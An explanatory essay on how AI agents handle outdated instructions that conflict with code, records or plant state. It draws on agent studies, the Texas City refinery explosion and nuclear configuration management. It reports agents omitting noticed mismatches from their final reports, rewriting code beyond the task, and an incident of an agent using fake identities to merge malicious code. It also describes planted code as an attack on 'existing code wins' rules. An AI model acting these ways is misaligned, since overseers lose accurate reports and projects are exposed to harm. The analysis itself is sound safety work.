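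In one set of experiments outside programming, agents nearly always acted on a newer record once they had seen it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short notes from earlier business decisions. Before making a new decision, the agents could look up the source records for two of the notes. One note said that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and that the company must not repeat it. A newer record in the archive withdrew this ban. The main test used six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

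The agents looked up the note with the ban only about one time in five, and 77.3% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When the researcher replaced one of the two look-ups with the relevant record, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with the newer record, up from 34 of 150, so the agents' mistake in this case was in choosing what to check.

The archive returned the old record with a note that another had superseded it, and put the new record underneath, which made the conflict easy to settle. The coding agents in Xu and Wu's projects had two sources that disagreed, and neither was marked as out of date. This difference could explain much of the gap between the two results, and it supports the document-control practice of writing a document's status on the document itself.

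Nakayashiki also found that the agents chose better when one added sentence told them to give priority to notes that state a limit on an action they are considering. In a related test with three such notes, the added sentence raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. Under that rule, the agent at the tank would give priority to the fill limit. But in these scenarios the outdated note was too cautious, so following it meant missing an opportunity. None had a newer record that made a limit stricter, as the tank did.

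Agents can also misread the signs of which source is newer. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry with one meeting room and an old note with another. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the plain note, but it always followed the most misleading of the versions altered to look newer than the calendar. Dating the note just one day later caused most of the effect.

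This could easily happen by accident. If someone copies revision 7 of the tank procedure into a new folder, the copy may get a later file date than revision 8. An agent should therefore ignore the file date and go by the effective date. Hu and Ramachandran got nearly perfect answers from models of every size by resolving the conflict before the text reached the model. Their models are far smaller than those in current agents, which may handle dates better.

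Leaving both versions in the context can also lower accuracy. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory systems on real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. A plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. In another comparison, two methods ranked the same statement first for every question, but one also returned older versions below it. When the statements had no dates, these older versions lowered the accuracy of the two models reading the results by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

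### What counted as noticing

The three main studies measured different things under the name of noticing:

| Study | What counted as noticing | How often | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wu | The final reply names the conflict | 79 of 80 runs (Claude Code), 2 of 80 (Codex CLI) | New code in the wrong convention; 17 runs broke existing tests |
| *When Instruction Files Go Stale* | The final reply names the outdated path or layout | 21 of 133 runs that used the path | Extra steps, and test runs that tested nothing |
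| Chao and colleagues | The model answers correctly when asked whether the old fact still holds | 92% (Type I) and 69% (Type II) for the best plain model | Advice that no longer suits the user |

A final reply can understate what an agent noticed. Haiku often remarked during its work in aghub that the layout differed from the instruction file, but left this out of its report. Codex CLI must have registered the difference in some form in the 20 runs where it rewrote modules to remove it. A direct question, such as "is 75% still the limit?", can overstate what an agent would notice unprompted, because it points the model to the fact it should doubt.

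The consequences depended more on the kind of mismatch than on whether the agent reported it. Agents almost always recovered from a path that no longer existed, even when they didn't report it, because the missing path interrupted their work. An outdated convention, an old fact about the user, or the outdated fill step causes no such interruption.

It also matters when the agent reports the mismatch. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code's reports came in the final reply, after it had written the code. That can be soon enough for a software team, because a reviewer can read the report and reject the change. But a report that the procedure and the technical record disagree is of little use if it comes after liquid has entered the vapour line.

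Other work suggests that agents are also reluctant to ask. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on sets of conflicting personal memories. It found that the models "recognize conflict more reliably than they act under it". They were better at perceiving and diagnosing a conflict than at expressing suitable doubt or asking for clarification.

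### What nobody has tested

These experiments cover programming, personal assistance and invented business decisions. None of them put an agent in charge of equipment or gave it an approved operating procedure that conflicted with a plant's records. The closest evidence is mixed. Xu and Wu's results suggest an agent might fill the tank to 75% and mention the other figure afterwards. Claude Code's resistance to the file on money and configuration suggests it might hold back when the stakes are higher. Neither result is enough to predict what an agent would do with a safe limit.

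The agents in the coding experiments also had nobody to ask. Xu and Wu's agents worked unattended from a feature request, and the agents in pyflow, aghub and cog had only a bug report. These experiments therefore couldn't show whether an agent would have stopped to ask a supervisor. Procedure adherence depends on this step, so it remains largely untested for outdated instructions.

Researchers could test this inexpensively with a simulated tank. The agent would receive revision 7 as its instruction, and it would have access to a technical record that gives the limit as 65% and a way to contact a supervisor. Researchers could count how often it opens the valve for a full fill, how often it asks first, and how often it stops at 65% without telling anyone, leaving the procedure uncorrected. They would also need runs in which the two sources agree, to see how often the agent stops for no reason.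 Finally, they would need runs in which the procedure is right and the record is out of date, because otherwise an agent that always trusted the record would get a perfect score.

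## When the document and the system disagree, which one is wrong?

A mismatch doesn't always mean the document is out of date, so an agent that always trusts the system can be wrong. In the tank with the automatic shut-off, revision 7 calls for 75%, but the inflow stops when the gauge reads 65%. The agent would see the same two numbers in each of the following cases, but the remedy differs. The procedure may be out of date because engineers lowered the limit. Somebody may have lowered the shut-off for a test, without authority, and never reset it. Or the gauge may be reading low, and the tank may really be 75% full.

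### Texas City

An outdated procedure, an unapproved practice and a false reading contributed to an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators starting up a unit overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower until flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and caught fire.

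The written procedure told operators to fill the bottom of the tower until the level instrument read 50%, about 6.5 feet, and to put the outlet valve under automatic control. Managers certified the procedure every year as up to date and complete. But in 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including the one that ended in the explosion, operators filled the tower beyond the instrument's range. They also often worked the valve by hand. They did both because the level tended to swing sharply during start-up, and losing it could have damaged a furnace. The procedure covered neither these swings nor changes to the unit, such as lower settings for the tower's relief valves. BP's policy required a management-of-change review for revisions to a start-up procedure, but managers let operators alter steps without one.

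The level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a body hanging in it, so once the liquid covered that body, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. Technicians should have calibrated the instrument for the hot, light liquid in the tower, but the calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid, and technicians did not normally receive the sheet.

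When the start-up resumed at 9:51 am, the instrument read 97%. Heating then made the liquid less dense, and by 1:04 pm the reading had fallen to 78%, or about 7.9 feet. The actual level was 158 feet, because liquid had been flowing into the tower for about three hours and almost none had been flowing out. The Board's tests showed that a completely covered instrument would read 78% at the density of the hot liquid.

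The control board operator believed the reading because he expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. A separate alarm should have sounded at about 7.9 feet, but it was broken, and he took its silence as confirmation. The sight glass, a window for viewing the liquid, had for years been too dirty to use. Staff had reported problems with the level instrument before the start-up, but supervisors decided there was no time to repair it. A supervisor initialled the step for checking alarms and instruments, although technicians had not tested most of the alarms.

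BP said afterwards that following the procedure would have prevented the disaster, and it was probably right. Even the false reading stayed well above 50%, so a valve under automatic control would have kept letting liquid out. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that the company's final report treated staff's failure to follow procedures as a critical factor. But the US Chemical Safety Board held management responsible for letting the procedure go out of date, which taught staff to treat it as loose guidance.

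The procedure was therefore outdated in several ways but still gave the safer instruction about the level. The operators' practice was newer and took account of the swings, but it was more dangerous. An agent that learned the job from the earlier start-ups would have learned to overfill the tower.

Checking the system might not have helped either, because the false reading came partly from an outdated document, the 1975 data sheet. A material balance would have been a better check because it compares how much liquid enters and leaves, so it does not depend on the level instrument. The procedure did not require one, and the control system displayed the two flows on separate screens. Even this check would have needed care, because the outflow meter showed 4,300 barrels a day after the operator had closed the valve, when little or nothing was flowing.

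### Three things that must agree

Nuclear facilities deal with such conflicts through configuration management, which includes controlling changes as they happen and resolving mismatches found later. In 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) attributed up to a quarter of the events in its incident reporting system, on average, to configuration errors or deficiencies.

The US Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016) is a standard written mainly for the department's nuclear facilities. It aims to keep three things consistent throughout a facility's life, which the IAEA explained in plain words in a 2010 safety report:

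- the design requirements, or "what needs to be there";
- the physical configuration, or "what is actually there";
- the documentation, or "what we say is there".

Any two of these can disagree. A drawing may omit an installed valve, a worn pump may no longer deliver the flow its design requires, or an operating procedure may contradict a design calculation.

When the plant and a document disagree, the US Department of Energy calls for a technical review against the design requirements. The reviewer determines which of the two is wrong and must be changed, without presuming that either is correct. The facility must specify who may approve the resolution.

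The standard also distinguishes as-found from as-built documents. An as-found document records what an inspector saw and marks where that differs from the approved documents. An as-built document has also passed a check against the design requirements. If an agent edits an instruction file to match the code, the result is only an as-found document. The file may accurately describe a fault, which the next agent will then read as an instruction.

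This method depends on knowing the design requirements and the reasons for them, which engineers call the design basis. The IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) explains that the design basis can deteriorate or be lost when an organisation controls changes poorly. Engineers then have to reconstruct it. At Flixborough, nobody had ever worked out a safe pressure for the bypass, so there was no design basis to reconstruct.

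### Resolving one discrepancy

According to the IAEA, the most common mismatch is between a design drawing and an installed component. Its method for resolving one also works for the tank, where the procedure says 75% and the inflow has stopped at 65%:

1. The agent closes the inlet and reports both figures, along with the revision it was following. It does not change the procedure or the shut-off.
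2. A technician checks the gauge. The tank holds 10,000 litres and was empty at the start, so it should contain 6,500 litres at 65%. A meter on the inlet shows that about 6,500 litres went in, so the gauge is probably right.
3. An engineer looks up the design requirement, which is that no liquid may enter the vapour line. The calculation based on the height of the line gives a limit of 65%.
4. The engineer considers whether to change the requirement, then the equipment, then the documents. The requirement is still valid and the shut-off meets it, so only the procedure is wrong.
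5. The authorised person approves this conclusion. The engineers issue revision 8, correct the other documents that contain the old figure, and record why 65% is right.

With different evidence, the same steps would have led to a different result. If the meter had shown 7,500 litres, the technician would have had to find out whether the gauge or the meter was wrong before anyone changed the procedure. If there had been no vapour line and the calculation had still given 75%, someone would have had to reset the shut-off, and revision 7 would have remained in force.

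### What an agent could use as a third reference

To judge between an instruction file and the code, an agent needs a third reference independent of both. Few software projects have written design requirements as detailed as a nuclear plant's, but existing tests are an obvious candidate because they specify what the program must do. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the original tests exposed most of Codex CLI's rewrites, but Claude Code passed them in every run while mostly following the outdated file. Tests can show that a change has broken the program, but they usually can't show whether the team wants print or logging, since the program works with either.

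When no suitable test exists, a tool can create one from the documentation. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read a function's documentation and write tests for the behaviour it describes. If the existing code fails a test, the model writes a new version of the function from the same documentation and runs the test on that. The tool reports a mismatch only if the new version passes, because a test that both versions fail may itself be wrong.

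Kiecker and colleagues give the example of a text-matching function in Apache's commons-lang library that was described as ignoring capitalisation but did not. The developers corrected one word in the description. A test could show that the code and the description disagreed, but only the developers could say which behaviour they wanted. Kiecker and colleagues also advise against fixing such mismatches automatically, because developers often prefer a tool that offers advice to one that acts without oversight.

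Tests can also be wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026) covers coding tasks in which the description and the tests contradict each other, by accident or because an attacker has altered the tests. It translates both into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and can then prove that no program could satisfy both. Such a proof gives an agent good grounds to stop, but it does not show which one to correct.

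Tests also don't help much if an agent wrote them together with the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that such tests are not independent evidence, because the user must also check whether they capture what was intended. An agent judging a disputed convention should therefore give more weight to tests that people approved before the dispute began.

Many instructions, such as the steps for installing a program, have no test. *READU* (2026), a tool for finding errors in README files, compares the text with sources inside the project, such as its configuration, or outside it, such as the interface of a library the project uses.

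Change records can show whether somebody intended the difference. If someone titled a reviewed change "Replace print with logging" and wrote in its description that the whole team should now use logging, an instruction to use print is probably outdated. If the records don't include a reason, the agent can ask the owner, who may know it.

### The cost of guessing

Without a third reference, an agent has to trust the document, trust the system, or stop. The calculation below shows how the choice depends on the consequences. Its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

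Let p be the probability that the document is outdated, so the probability that the system is wrong is 1 − p. If an agent follows the document, its expected loss is p times the loss from wrongly following the document. If it follows the system, its expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from wrongly following the system. Stopping has a fixed loss.

Suppose an agent is setting up a new server. The security guide requires encrypted connections, but the existing servers also accept unencrypted ones. If the guide is outdated and the agent follows it, some older programs can't connect. If the existing servers are misconfigured and the agent copies them, it may expose customers' data, which is much worse. If the agent were instead choosing between print and logging, either mistake would be easy to correct.

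| | Server security | Print or logging |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the document is outdated (p) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost of wrongly following the document | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of wrongly following the system | 100 | 1 |
| Expected cost of following the document | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Expected cost of following the system | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Cost of stopping | 5 | 5 |
| Cheapest choice | Stop | Follow the system |

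For the server, the agent should stop even though the guide is probably outdated, because the less likely mistake would cause such a large loss. With the losses assumed here, stopping has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.5 and 0.95. For print or logging, it never does, because stopping causes a larger loss than either mistake.

A small change in p changes the answer for the server. At 0.96, following the system would have an expected loss of 4, the lowest of the choices. An agent can hardly distinguish a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.96, so it should not rely on its own estimate when a mistake could be serious.

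Searching the change records for a third reference can have a lower expected loss than stopping. Suppose the search adds a loss of 1 and points to the wrong side 3% of the time. For the server, the expected loss is 1 + 0.03 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100), or about 1.6. This stays below the loss from stopping until the search's error rate reaches about 21%.

The model assumes that exactly one side is wrong, but at Texas City both were, since the procedure was outdated and the reading was false. It also counts each decision once, although many agents may repeat the same mistake until somebody corrects the source. Stopping may therefore be worth more than the model suggests if it leads to a correction, or less if nobody answers. An average can also hide a small chance of killing someone, which a plant should not accept to avoid many short delays.

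The model also leaves out actions that are safe whichever side is right. If the procedure gives a fill level of 75%, the technical record gives 65% and the gauge is working, the agent can fill the tank to 65% and report the conflict. At worst, the batch is smaller. This works only when one choice is clearly more cautious, which is not true of print and logging.

### A rule that existing code wins

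In the calculation, Xu and Wu's one-sentence fix, which puts existing code ahead of documentation, amounts to assuming that p is 1. The assumption is reasonable for naming, formatting or logging in a project whose code is consistent and whose instruction file nobody maintains. A mistake there does little harm, and a reviewer can reverse it. The fix also leaves in place rules that do not describe the code.

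Xu and Wu go further and suggest that the makers of coding agents build the rule into their system prompts. A user who adds the rule may know that the project's file is neglected, but a maker would apply it to every team, including those that have just decided to change their code and recorded the decision in the file.

A rule that favours existing code can also be ambiguous, because the code may be inconsistent. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add a function to a small web application for managing tasks and projects. Each function could be written in two acceptable ways, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. When the request told agents to follow the existing conventions and all the existing code used the option they would not normally choose, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

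The researchers then made the code inconsistent. When the three task files used one option and the three project files used the other, agents adding a task function copied the task files 96% of the time. When only one file used an option, moving that example to a different task file could change how often agents copied it from 0% to 100%. So if one nearby file stores money as floating-point numbers, an agent may copy the fault even though the rest of the project uses whole cents, and its new code then gives the next agent another example to copy.

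Zhu and colleagues note that existing code rarely shows why it was written that way, so an agent can't easily distinguish a deliberate choice from an old habit. A written rule can override the existing style. When agents were asked to add a feature in four open-source projects, they wrote working code in the newly desired style in none of 120 trials without a rule, and in 117 of 120 when a rule in the instruction file gave the new style priority. Agents will follow a written priority whichever side it favors, so it is important that it favors the right one.

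Under the same blanket rule, industry would have accepted the Flixborough bypass and a Boeing door plug without its bolts, because both were what was "actually there". The physical configuration of equipment shows that somebody built or altered it, but not that anyone with authority approved it.

The instruction hierarchy protects agents from planted text, but a rule that existing code takes precedence weakens that protection. An attacker who gets one file accepted into a project could make an unsafe practice, such as not checking a server's identity before sending it data, look like a convention. *SpecGuard* cites a UK AI Security Institute incident in which an agent used fake identities to request that malicious code be merged into an open-source project. Xu and Wu's projects contained no planted code, so their results do not show how often agents would copy it.

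A narrower rule would avoid much of this risk. For names, formatting and logging, the agent would follow the code and list any inconsistencies. For money, permissions, security and deletion of data, it would look for a third reference and ask the owner if it found none. It would not treat a comment in the code as permission to do something outside the task in either case. The agent would have to recognise which kind of conflict it faces. Xu and Wu tested only the general rule.

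### Measuring which side is usually wrong

Existing studies do not give a reliable value for p because of how researchers chose their cases. Xu and Wu made the file outdated in every project. Kiecker and colleagues collected their 71 real inconsistencies from changes in which developers had corrected the documentation, so the document was always wrong there too. By contrast, the project whose instruction file banned the MUI library was gradually removing that library, so the code had to change.

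A better estimate would start with a random sample of mismatches from many projects. Researchers would ask each project's owners which side was wrong and why, and check the answers against change records from the time. Counting which side developers eventually edited would be easier but misleading, since changing one line in an instruction file takes less work than changing code in dozens of places. Researchers should separate the results by kind of mismatch, because p may differ greatly between file paths and security settings.

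Nuclear facilities may already have much of the data needed to answer this question. Inspectors record differences between the plant and its documents, and the US Department of Energy recommends tracking the resulting changes through a design change document. An analyst could count how often resolving a difference meant changing the document, the plant or the design requirements, and how often the original reading turned out to be false.

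Researchers could test the rules themselves by extending Xu and Wu's experiment. They would add some projects in which the file records a new decision that the code does not yet follow, and others in which an attacker has planted unsafe code. Agents would work under the general rule, the narrower one, or a rule to follow the file over the code, and could contact an owner. The researchers would score the harm done by mistakes and interruptions. They would also vary the share of projects with outdated files, because a rule that works best when nine files in ten are outdated may do worse than stopping to ask when only five in ten are.
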